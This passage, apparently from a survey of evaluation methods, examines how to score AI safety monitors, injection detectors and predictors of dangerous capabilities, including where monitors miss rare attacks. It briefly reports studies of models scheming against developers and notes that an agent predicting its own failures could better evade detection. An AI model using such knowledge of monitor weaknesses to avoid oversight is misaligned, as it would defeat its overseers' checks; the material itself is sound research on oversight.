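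Routing saves little if the cheap detector is weak and the limit on misses is strict. In tests by Lan and colleagues, each of three detectors had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer, GPT-5.5, to keep the whole system from missing more than 1% of attacks. The system then wrongly blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs. GPT-5.5's threshold was chosen to avoid misses, and it had flagged 98.6% of the harmless examples in the calibration data.

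### What ECE can miss

Most of these studies use ECE to judge whether a repair worked. ECE depends on how the items are binned, but this is less of a problem in large tests than in the six-case example. *Safety-Flag*, with about 1,400 items, found nearly the same ECE values and the same order of models whether bins had equal widths or equal numbers of items.

A more serious weakness is that ECE barely rises when a monitor misses attacks, if attacks are rare. Biswas (2026) proves in *Confidently Wrong* that m confidently missed attacks among N cases can add at most m/N to ECE. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that scores every case zero misses every attack but has an ECE of only 0.001.

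Biswas gives an example from a Prompt Guard 2 detector tested on documents with hidden harmful instructions. The detector's low ECE of 0.062 was only slightly better than the 0.072 it would have got by scoring every document zero, because the test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. On the attacks alone, its error was 0.907. Biswas takes this as evidence of severe miscalibration, but like *Safety-Flag*'s separate figures for harmful and harmless items, it mostly reflects missed attacks. Giving every document the base rate would be calibrated overall and still produce an error of 0.928 on the attacks.

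A repair can also worsen ECE while improving a proper score. When Lan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to GPT-5.5's stated probabilities, ECE worsened from 0.221 to 0.269, but the log score improved from 0.664 to 0.550. The repair reduced the model's confidence in its worst mistakes, which affects the log score more than ECE.

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE treats equal gaps between confidence and accuracy as equally serious. It counts a gap of 0.05 both when a model states 95% confidence but is right 90% of the time and when it states 55% but is right 50% of the time. The model makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies in the first case, but only about 11% more in the second.

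One proposed measure adds 1/(1 − confidence) for every wrong verdict and divides the total by the number of all verdicts. A calibrated model has an expected score of 1. One wrong verdict in 1,000, made with 99.999% confidence, raises the score to at least 100 but adds at most 0.001 to ECE.

They tested this measure on 15 datasets, using models trained with XGBoost, a common machine-learning method. It was more than one standard deviation above 1 on six datasets without repair, eleven after isotonic regression and three after Platt scaling. Chance alone would produce about two such results if the models were calibrated, so the three after Platt scaling are not concerning. With a stricter limit of three standard deviations, the counts were two, ten and none.

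Isotonic regression did badly because it can assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If none of the 3,000 lowest-scored transcripts in the labelled data is harmful, it gives them all a probability of 0, although the labels show only that the harm rate among such transcripts is probably below 1 in 1,000. A single harmful transcript given a probability of 0 in later traffic would make the monitor's log score infinite.

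## How should predictors of dangerous capabilities be scored?

A capability predictor needs accurate numbers if a developer will compare its forecasts with a fixed danger threshold, such as solving 40% of the tasks in a hacking test. A predictor can rank every model correctly and still place all of them below the threshold, even if some exceed it. Correct ranking is enough when the developer only has to decide which models or tasks to test first.

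The right score also depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts whether a model will succeed at a single task, the outcome is yes or no, and AUC, calibration error and the Brier score apply as they do to safeguards. If it forecasts a model's overall score on a test, the outcome is a number, and the usual measures are rank correlation and mean error, the average distance between forecast and result. If it forecasts whether a model will cross a danger line, the outcome is again yes or no, but each model supplies only one. Skill at one kind of forecast doesn't guarantee skill at another, since a predictor may correctly forecast that a model will solve 30 of 100 tasks without being able to identify which 30.

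### Five models and a danger line

Suppose five models succeed at 5%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, and the developer considers any rate above 40% dangerous. Predictors R and L forecast the rates before the test.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 5% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Predictor R | 1% | 3% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
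| Predictor L | 10% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 48% |

R ranks the models in the correct order, so its rank correlation is 1. L swaps the two weakest models and the two strongest, so eight of the ten pairs agree with the true order and its Kendall correlation is 0.6. But R's forecasts are too low by 22.2 percentage points on average, and its highest forecast is only half the danger line, so a developer who trusts R would conclude that none of the models is dangerous. L's mean error is 7.4 points, and it places both dangerous models above the line.

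The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is also higher for R, at 0.99 compared with 0.93. Multiplying all the forecasts by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it can't show that they are all too low.

L's swaps do no harm here because each involves two models on the same side of the line. Both predictors have an AUC of 1 for ranking the dangerous models above the others. R's only fault is its scale. Multiplying its forecasts by 3.5 would put both dangerous models above the line and cut its mean error to 4.2 points, which is better than L's. But the developer can find that factor only by testing some models first, and it may not hold for the next, more capable one. L's success also depends on where the line happens to be. If the line were at 55%, L would miss the most dangerous model, which it places at 48%.

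### Success on a single task

*PredictaBoard* compares predictors of whether a language model will answer a question correctly. Each predictor uses the question to estimate the chance of success before the model answers. The benchmark's 41 models vary widely in accuracy, which makes their predictors' Brier scores hard to compare.

A predictor can get a low Brier score when successes are rare by always stating the base rate, which here is the model's success rate, q. If a model solves 2% of tasks, a predictor that gives every task a 2% chance of success scores about 0.02 without distinguishing between tasks. A predictor with real skill can score 0.10 on a model that solves half its tasks, which looks five times worse. Success rates for dangerous capabilities often start near zero, so the Brier score would tend to get worse as models improve, even if the predictor's skill stayed the same.

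*PredictaBoard* therefore also uses a score that the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. For a forecast a, it calculates how much lower the squared error is than if the predictor had stated q:

success: (1 − q)² − (1 − a)²

failure: q² − a²

The score compares the predictor's stated probability of success on a task, a, with the model's overall success rate, q. It subtracts the squared error of a from the squared error of q, then divides the difference by (1 − q)² if a is above q, and by q² otherwise. Always stating q then gives an average of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1, whatever the success rate. If a model succeeds at 20% of tasks and the predictor states a 60% chance of success on one task, the predictor scores 0.75 if the model succeeds and −0.5 if it fails.

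Most of the predictors did slightly better or slightly worse than the baseline, which was random guessing for AUC and always stating q for the Winkler score. The best had AUCs near 0.7 and Winkler scores near 0.15. The predictors built with XGBoost had worse Winkler scores than the others, which suggests poor calibration. All the results, especially for calibration, were worse on questions from a different benchmark.

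A user may care more about how much work she can safely give the model than about the predictor itself. *PredictaBoard* measures this as the share of questions she can give the model while keeping its error rate on them below a limit, such as 5%.

| | Accuracy | Brier score of its predictor | Brier score from stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.66 | 0.132 | 0.224 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.029 | 0.250 |

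System A answers more questions correctly, but the user can safely accept a larger share of System B's answers. B's predictor shows her which half of the questions to reject, whereas A's failures are harder to predict. Compared with always predicting the system's overall accuracy, A's predictor reduces the Brier score by 41% and B's reduces it by 88%, so the difference in success rates doesn't explain the gap in Brier scores.

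With real models, one combination of model and predictor was better when the user tolerated 20% errors, and another was better when she tolerated 10%. For limits stricter than 5%, the acceptable share fell to nearly zero for every combination, although such strict limits matter most when an error could be catastrophic.

For dangerous tasks, the user would want to reverse this measure and find the share on which she can be confident that the model will *fail*. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a model that always succeeds at designing a weapon is perfectly predictable. Neither a better predictor nor a better safeguard makes a model safer.

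### When AUC and calibration choose different predictors

The predictors in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* show a consistent reversal. The study tested a fine-tuned language model, a predictor that uses ratings of each question's demands, and one that uses embeddings of the question's words. The table gives averages over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

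| | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, embeddings | AUC, demands | ECE, fine-tuned | ECE, embeddings | ECE, demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.840 | 0.805 | 0.839 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| New tasks | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.075 | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| New benchmarks | 0.692 | 0.480 | 0.747 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.037 |

The fine-tuned predictor has a better AUC than the embeddings predictor in every row, but a worse ECE. The same reversal appears for 12 of the 15 individual models on familiar tasks and 11 on new tasks, but only seven on new benchmarks. In the last row, the embeddings predictor ranks questions slightly worse than chance, so anyone who chose it for its ECE would get forecasts that don't help identify which questions a model can answer. The predictor based on demands avoids this dilemma because it has the best ECE in every row and the best AUC on new material.

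A language model can also predict its own success. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then give ratings from 1 to 10, including for their confidence, the effort required, their ability and how pleasant the task was. Effort or ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. On average, each model's most predictive rating beat confidence by 7 to 10 AUC points (out of 100), though choosing that rating after seeing the results inflates the gap somewhat.

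Ratings of effort did best on both calibration and discrimination. Confidence separated right from wrong answers reasonably well but was poorly calibrated. Pleasantness had a low calibration error despite discriminating poorly, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute to the ratings being close to the mean. The calibration results depend on how one converts ratings into probabilities, since an effort rating of 7 isn't itself a chance of success.

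### Knowing when to act

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested what models do with such forecasts. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write a piece of code. Success earned a dollar and failure cost a dollar, and the model could decline. The model was capable of fulfilling half of the contracts, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average. The expected profit per contract is

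(share of feasible contracts accepted − share of infeasible contracts accepted) / 2

This is half the Youden index at the threshold the model uses. A good AUC means a profitable threshold exists, but the model still has to choose one.

GPT-4.1's AUC improved slightly over the nine contracts, but it kept accepting too many of them and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUC didn't improve, but it learned to accept only about half of the contracts and its profit rose. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, so most of the gain came from greater caution rather than better probability estimates. Someone who compared only AUCs would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4.1 was the model that learned to make better decisions.

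All the models were overconfident, and their choices were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. Their overconfidence is partly good news for safety. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent that can predict when it will fail is more dangerous, because a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection. They warn that calibration could improve quickly, and the newest models they tested date from late 2025.

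### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor can get a high AUC by separating hard tasks from easy ones, even if it cannot detect when a particular attempt is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every attempt with its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUC is 0.5 because all ten attempts have the same score.

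Calibration metrics don't reveal this weakness either. Nine of the ten attempts that the predictor scored 0.9 failed, as did one of the ten it scored 0.1, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.09, much better than the 0.25 it would get by predicting the overall failure rate of 0.5 for every attempt.

The effect is large in real benchmarks. Over 99.93% of the pairs behind the AUC compared attempts at different tasks or by different models. A predictor based only on how hard each task was for each model reached an AUC of 0.945, while real monitors that used the early part of a run had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. Stopping runs early when they were predicted to fail became worthwhile only when that AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

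Someone who wants to know which kinds of attack a model could carry out can use a predictor of task difficulty. But deciding whether to interrupt an attack in progress requires the AUC within tasks, which can be measured only if the agent attempts the same task several times.

### Overall scores

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict how well GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done on benchmarks from only a description of each test. They collected 2,290 results from published papers and removed the benchmarks' names. The table shows some of the results for papers from 2023 and 2024.

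| Predictor | Mean error (points) | Correlation with true scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 0.40 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.9 | 0.30 |
| Always the average score | 21.4 | none |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.4 | 0.44 |

GPT-5 has the highest correlation and the smallest mean error. Qwen2.5-72B has the second-highest correlation, but its mean error is larger than that of always predicting the average score. The nearest-neighbours method, which averages the scores of tests with similar descriptions, has a smaller error than Qwen2.5-72B but a clearly lower correlation. As with R and L, the choice between these two depends on whether someone needs the scores or only a list of tests from easiest to hardest.

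Park and colleagues conclude that relative order is easier to predict than exact scores. Their results for safety benchmarks fit this. Across seven categories of 2025 benchmarks, GPT-5's predictions had their largest mean error on safety (15.8 points), but their correlation there was among the highest (0.74), though the category has only 63 results. An error of this size would be a serious problem near a danger threshold, because a forecast of 30% couldn't rule out a true score of 40%.

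### A trial in the laboratory

The forecasts closest to a real danger concern biology. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only internet access, and others also had language models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people, including superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three tasks.

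| | Internet only | With language models | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 13.6 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 6.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 29.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | |

A ranking metric can't separate the superforecasters from the virologists, because both groups expected the novices with language models to do better. The mean error separates them clearly, but this comparison of two medians comes from small groups, and the differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant.

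The order of the actual results is also uncertain, because the percentages correspond to about five people out of 76 and four out of 77, and the difference wasn't significant. But four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%, so chance doesn't explain the gap between that result and the median forecast of 27%. The forecasters overestimated how much the models could help novices, which is less dangerous than underestimating it.

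### Early warnings of scheming

Overestimates matter less for tests meant to give early warning, because the most serious failure for these tests is to miss a danger. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checked whether two sets of simpler tests had predicted how 22 models would behave in tests of scheming, where a model may deceive or work against its developers to pursue its goal. The simpler tests measured whether a model could reason about itself and about what others know.

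Apollo Research tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the simpler tests and one for the scheming tests. A miss was a model that scored high on scheming without triggering the warning. Some pairs had few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold, around 0.85, was so high that few models could reach it. The simpler tests also explained little of the variation in scheming scores, and Apollo Research judged them "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes use.

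The easy versions gave somewhat useful predictions, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. In one task, a model had to write an email containing a word that a hidden filter kept changing. Without a hint, even very capable models often didn't check their output and scored zero. A test that depends on one unusual insight can therefore give a very capable model a low score.

Even a strong correlation would not have made the tests safe to rely on as a warning. R's forecasts explain nearly all the variation in the true success rates (the squared correlation is 0.98), yet R gives no warning at the 40% threshold. Miss and false-alarm rates at stated thresholds directly measure how reliable the warning is.

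### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some dangers are so rare that an ordinary test never shows them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the chance that each test query produces a harmful answer, even for queries that have produced none so far. They then use the ten riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set.

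The method assumes that the logarithm of this chance shrinks towards zero by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, so the method forecasts a 10⁻² chance for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. A behaviour that would almost never appear in a test of 1,000 queries could therefore easily appear once the model is in use.

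Jones and colleagues measured errors mainly in powers of ten. The plain difference between forecast and result averaged less than 0.02 in their main misuse test, but even a tiny difference can be a serious error when the event is rare. If the true chance of a harmful answer is one in 100,000 per query and the forecast is one in a million, the difference is less than 0.00001. Over 100,000 queries, though, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, and the forecast implies 10%. Squaring the error would make this mistake look even smaller, just as the Brier score gives little weight to rare events.

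When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, Jones and colleagues' method was within a factor of ten of the true risk for 86% of the misuse forecasts. They also counted how often each method underestimated the risk, since this gives developers a false sense of security. Their method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a bell curve.

They also used the forecasts purely for ranking, to decide which of two models would find the more dangerous query for a given budget. The choice was right in 63% of all cases and in 79% of those where the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the more common winner was right in 54% of all cases. These tests covered increases of at most a thousandfold, and the queries in the small and large sets came from the same source, whereas real attackers would adapt.

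### Why few events are a problem

Forecasts of whether a model will cross a danger threshold are hard to check for calibration, because there are few models and even fewer cross it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten new models a 10% chance of crossing, and none does. If the true chance is 10%, this happens 35% of the time. If it is 20%, this still happens 11% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, ten models without a crossing rule out only chances above 26%. A test with an 80% chance of distinguishing 20% from 10% would need about 70 independent models.

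Ranking metrics have the same problem. If no model crosses the threshold, AUC is undefined because there are no pairs to compare. If one of ten models does, a random ranking has a one in ten chance of putting it first and getting a perfect AUC. Even a Kendall correlation of 0.6 or better, like L's, would occur in 12% of random orderings of five models.

Forecasters can be scored on more outcomes if they predict whether a model will succeed on each of many tasks, but those outcomes aren't independent. A forecaster who underestimates a new model will probably underestimate it on most tasks. Her results on a thousand tasks can show whether she is calibrated about that model, but they are much weaker evidence of whether she will be calibrated about the next one.

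For the largest risks, nobody can check the forecast directly in time. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least a trillion dollars of damage. At that rate, one would occur about every 330 years. Parry and colleagues looked instead at the forecasters who had done best on 12 questions with known answers. Most of them were superforecasters, and the group's median was 0.18%. Accuracy on those questions is a reasonable substitute for a direct check, but skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting outbreaks.

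### Testing developers on their own predictions

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan's post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests testing how well developers can predict their models' evaluation results. The developer first gives a regulator its test results. The regulator then prepares new tests of the same general kind, describes them in detail, and asks the developer to predict, without running them, whether the model will succeed at each one. If the developer predicts badly, it probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to real use. The regulator could then require more testing or closer monitoring, or block the model's release.

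Chan's example uses yes-or-no predictions and treats accuracy near 50% as a sign of poor understanding. This benchmark works only if the model succeeds at about half of the tests, because always answering "no" gives high accuracy when successes are rare. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with outsiders who know only basic facts such as the model's size, which would remove most of this problem. Asking for probabilities would also help, because the regulator could then calculate both an AUC and a proper score.

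Chan argues that underestimating a capability may be worse than overestimating it, because a developer that underestimates might release a harmful model. But if the regulator penalizes underestimates more heavily, developers will have a reason to exaggerate their models' capabilities. As possible remedies, Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind each prediction or penalizing developers that consistently overestimate.

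The exaggeration does less harm if the regulator knows how large it should be. Suppose the penalty is 4 for each percentage point of underestimation and 1 for each point of overestimation. The developer then minimizes its expected penalty by stating a figure that it thinks has an 80% chance of being high enough, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The regulator can read the forecast as a cautious upper estimate instead of a best guess. Under this rule, R's average penalty is 88.8 and L's is 23.6.

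Alternatively, the regulator could ask for the probability that the model will cross the danger line, score the answer with a strictly proper rule, and act whenever the stated probability exceeds 20%. The developer would then gain nothing by exaggerating, and the regulator would exercise its caution through the 20% threshold. Both schemes assume that the developer cares mainly about its score. If a high forecast would delay a profitable release, the developer may state a low probability and accept a bad score.

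Chan is unsure whether prediction tests are worth the effort. A developer that doubts its evaluation results could run more evaluations instead, and if nobody can predict the results well, the tests won't show which developers understand their models better.

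## Which metric should an oversight decision rely on?

An operator should choose the metric that measures the consequences of her decision. If a safeguard blocks cases automatically and she knows how harmful a false alarm is relative to a missed case, she should use net benefit, which counts the harmful cases the safeguard catches and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. If the safeguard fills a review queue of fixed size, she should use the number of harmful cases that reach the reviewers. AUC and the Brier score average over many possible decisions, so they are most useful before she knows which decision she will face.

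### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a human review costs $5, whether or not the transcript turns out to be harmful, and a harmful transcript that nobody reviews does $100 of damage. Someone with perfect foresight would review only the harmful ones. Compared with her, an operator wastes $5 on each false alarm and loses an extra $95 on each miss. Flores and colleagues use this cost model, which Angstrom proposed for weather warnings in 1922, and divide both amounts by the damage. If c is the cost of acting divided by the damage (here 0.05), a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Regret is the average excess cost per case:

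regret = c × (share of cases that are false alarms) + (1 − c) × (share of cases that are misses)

If a transcript has a probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected regret of (1 − p)c, and leaving it alone has an expected regret of p(1 − c). Flagging is better when

(1 − p)c < p(1 − c)

The product pc appears on both sides, so the condition reduces to p > c. An operator with a calibrated monitor should therefore flag every transcript that scores above 0.05.

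This threshold holds only if a review prevents all the damage. If reviewers recognize only half of the harmful transcripts they read, a review of a harmful transcript saves $50 on average, and the threshold rises to 0.10.

Medical researchers usually report net benefit instead of regret. At a threshold t,

net benefit = (share of cases that are harmful and flagged) − t/(1 − t) × (share of cases that are false alarms)

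At a threshold of 0.2, four false alarms cancel out one caught case. The table applies this weighting to Monitors A and B. Monitor A ranks transcripts better than B, but its scores are far too high.

| Per 1,000 transcripts | Caught | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 100 | 900 | −125 |
| Monitor B | 60 | 180 | 15 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor A, recalibrated | 90 | 90 | 67.5 |

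B is worth as much as catching 15 harmful transcripts with no false alarms.

At a given threshold t, net benefit equals the base rate minus regret/(1 − t), so the two measures always rank monitors in the same order. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, prove that net benefit agrees in the same way with the height of the Murphy curve, which is twice the regret. They also suggest plotting the highest net benefit that recalibration alone could achieve. At a threshold of 0.2, that plot would show A's developer that correcting the scale is worth 192.5 caught cases per 1,000 transcripts.

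Adding up results from several thresholds requires more care. A developer might use one monitor to send transcripts for review when scores exceed 0.02 and to suspend an agent when they exceed 0.5. Adding the two net benefits assumes that catching a harmful case is worth the same in both uses. Adding the two heights of the Murphy curve assumes that the costs of a miss and a false alarm have the same sum in both. Neither assumption is safe here, since suspending an agent may prevent damage that reviewers would discover only afterwards. An earlier version of *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts* (Millard and Flach, 2025) treated differences in Murphy curve height as comparable across thresholds, but in the revised version, whether they are comparable depends on the costs. The developer can avoid the problem by converting both results to dollars before adding them.

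### Quotas and known thresholds

Flores and colleagues choose a metric based on whether the operator decides each case independently or has a quota that limits how many she can act on. Their choice also depends on whether she knows the threshold, or the size of the quota, when she chooses a model.

| | Independent decisions | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit | Precision or recall within the quota |
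| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score, log score | AUC, AUPRC |

Accuracy belongs in the top left cell only as a special case. It equals 1 minus twice the regret at c = 1/2, so it suits an operator who considers a miss exactly as bad as a false alarm.

With a known quota, the costs have no effect on which model is best. Suppose the operator reviews K transcripts and H of all the transcripts are harmful. If she finds F of them, she has K − F false alarms and H − F misses, and her total regret is

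c(K − F) + (1 − c)(H − F) = cK + (1 − c)H − F

Only F, the number of harmful transcripts found, differs between models, so the best model is the one with the highest F. Precision (F/K) and recall (F/H) give the same ranking because K and H are the same for every model.

The survey of 2,610 conference papers suggests that researchers often choose metrics from the wrong cell. Accuracy appeared in 56% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and in 61% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 79% reported AUC and 34% reported accuracy. Few papers reported proper scores.

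The evidence that these metrics don't suit the decisions is weaker. A stronger language model reread the papers and classified most of them as involving independent decisions. Flores and colleagues left this result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning. They checked only a handful of papers by hand.

### Automatic blocking at a set cost

A developer choosing a safeguard for automatic blocking should compare the candidates' net benefit at the thresholds they will use in practice. This comparison evaluates each score together with the method of setting its threshold. B is the better choice if the operator treats the scores as accurate probabilities, but A is better if she sets the threshold on labelled cases that resemble her traffic.

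The comparison should also include flagging everything and flagging nothing. Flagging everything can be a serious option, as when Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at the launch of Fable 5.

Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't a good substitute for net benefit here. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a decision at a fixed threshold requires calibration only at that threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a safeguard loses nothing by giving a score of 0.6 to cases that are harmful 90% of the time, because the operator should block them anyway, but ECE would count this as an error of 0.3. If the safeguard gives 0.04 to cases that are harmful 10% of the time, the gap is only 0.06, but the operator would let through cases that should be blocked.

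### A review queue of fixed size

With a quota of 180 reviews, reviewers find about twice as many harmful transcripts using A as using B. A's high group contains exactly 180 transcripts, of which 90 are harmful. B's high group contains 240, of which 60 are harmful, so a random 180 of them would include about 45 harmful ones. Raw A is therefore better than B for this task, although it is worse for automatic blocking. Recalibrating A would not change how many harmful transcripts the reviewers find.

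Calibration matters for deciding how many transcripts to review. If the team could read 300 transcripts, the last 120 would come from A's low group and contain only one or two harmful ones. At $5 per review and $100 of damage per harmful transcript, those reviews would cost $600 and prevent about $150 of damage. But A gives each of these transcripts a score of 0.5, so a team that trusted the scores would expect 60 of them to be harmful and conclude that it should hire more reviewers.

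Calibration also matters if two monitors feed the same queue. Suppose A watches one service and B another, each with 1,000 transcripts like those in the test, and the team can read 400 in total. A's low score of 0.5 is above B's high score of 0.25, so the team would read only A's transcripts and find about 93 harmful ones. With recalibrated scores, it would read A's high group and 220 transcripts from B's, and find about 145. Calculating AUC separately for each service wouldn't reveal this problem.

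Some quotas are flexible. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate how much of a model's net benefit remains when a hospital has, for example, only three intensive-care beds. The hospital can recover some of the lost benefit if it can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, though false positives then do more harm. An AI developer could similarly keep reviewers on call for transcripts that score above a high threshold. It would need a good ranking to order the regular queue and calibrated scores to decide when to call in an extra reviewer.

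### Before the threshold is known

Developers often choose a safeguard before anyone has agreed on how serious a miss would be. Under the taxonomy, they should then use a proper scoring rule, but medical statisticians disagree about whether the usual one is suitable.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that the Brier score depends on how common a disease is, so it can rank the wrong test higher when the disease is rare but missing it does serious harm. In their example, cancer has spread to the lymph nodes of 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is fairly harmless, so a risk threshold of about 5% makes sense. One test detects 95% of the cases but wrongly flags 50% of the other patients, while the second detects 50% of the cases and wrongly flags about 5% of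 the others. The last column comes from Flores and colleagues, who repeated the simulation and averaged only over thresholds from 5% to 20%.

| | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Brier score over 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.12 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.20 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.18 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |

The specific test has a better ordinary Brier score than the sensitive test, and even treating no one scores better than the sensitive test. These scores treat each test result as a probability of 0 or 1. When Assel and colleagues replace the results with the observed rates of disease, the specific test still has the better Brier score, at 0.117 compared with 0.139, so calibration isn't the main problem. Both tests have an AUC of 0.725, so AUC can't be used to choose between them either.

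A model with the more dangerous kind of miscalibration can also get the better Brier score. Two of their simulated models have the same AUC, but one overestimates risk and the other underestimates it. The underestimating model has the better Brier score (0.154 compared with 0.171) but the worse net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.148 compared with 0.158). A monitor that underestimated the risk of catastrophic behaviour in the same way would miss more of that behaviour than one that overestimated the risk, but would still get the better Brier score.

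Assel and colleagues object only to using the Brier score to decide whether a test should go into practice, which is a narrower objection than their paper's title suggests. They have used the score themselves in the early stages of building models, and they didn't examine versions of it that weight errors by how serious they are.

Flores and colleagues interpret the problem as one of averaging, because the Brier score includes cost ratios that no clinician would consider plausible. They reply with a version that averages regret only over a plausible range of thresholds, from l to u:

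average regret = [Brier score of clipped predictions − Brier score of clipped outcomes] / (2(u − l))

Clipping raises every value below l to l and lowers every value above u to u. A score of 0.6 and a score of 0.9 lead to the same action at every threshold up to 0.1, so the difference between them shouldn't count. (The paper's main text leaves out the 2 in the denominator, but its appendix derives it.)

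In the lymph-node example, the restricted score and net benefit at 5% both rank the sensitive test first and treating no one last. They disagree only about treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

The restriction also reverses the order of Monitors C and D, the calibrated pair whose ROC curves cross. If a miss is 9 to 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the plausible thresholds run from 0.02 to 0.10.

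| Thresholds | Average regret, C | Average regret, D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.026 |

The same thing happened with real data on breast cancer. Doctors disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model for a threshold of 2% and compared it with three others. It had by far the worst Brier score (0.0415 compared with 0.0263) but the best restricted score, about 18% lower than the others'. One of the other three had the highest AUC.

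The restricted score seems the better answer to the dispute if the evaluator can defend the range of thresholds. That will be harder in AI oversight than in medicine because the harms vary so much. Missing an agent that skips a test might be ten times as bad as a false alarm, while missing one that helps someone build a weapon might be 10,000 times as bad. These ratios correspond to thresholds of about 0.1 and 0.0001. Over that range, the restricted Brier score would give 90% of its weight to thresholds above 0.01. The restricted log score would give them about a third, because it weights the ratios evenly on a logarithmic scale. The log score is the better choice for a range this wide, though separate evaluations for minor and catastrophic harms would be clearer than either score.

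### When the base rate is uncertain

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* covers the opposite case, where the cost ratio is known but the base rate isn't. The evaluator sets the lowest and highest plausible base rates. For each rate in between, the method corrects the scores using Bayes' theorem, applies the threshold c and calculates net benefit. It then averages the results evenly over the log odds of the base rate, so rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 count about as much as those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Lowering the base rate has the same effect as raising the threshold on the original scores, so the average reduces to a clipped log score that is easy to calculate.

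Suppose a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. On the test set, where 10% of transcripts were harmful, D had a lower total loss than C. But if the base rate in use could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, C's average net benefit is about 1,080 caught cases per million transcripts, and D's is about 120. At most of these rates, too few of the transcripts in D's high group are harmful to make flagging them worthwhile. Anyone who compared the monitors at the test set's base rate would therefore have chosen D, when C is better for this range.

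The method requires defensible limits on the base rate, and the paper warns that its results can vary a lot between samples when costs are unequal. The paper also considers letting the costs vary at the same time, but the resulting formulas are hard to interpret.

### Approving a deployment on a forecast of risk

Approving a deployment is a single decision about one model, so a ranking metric is little help in making it. Suppose releasing the model would bring 1 unit of benefit and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. The developer should then release it only if the probability of disaster is below 0.1%.

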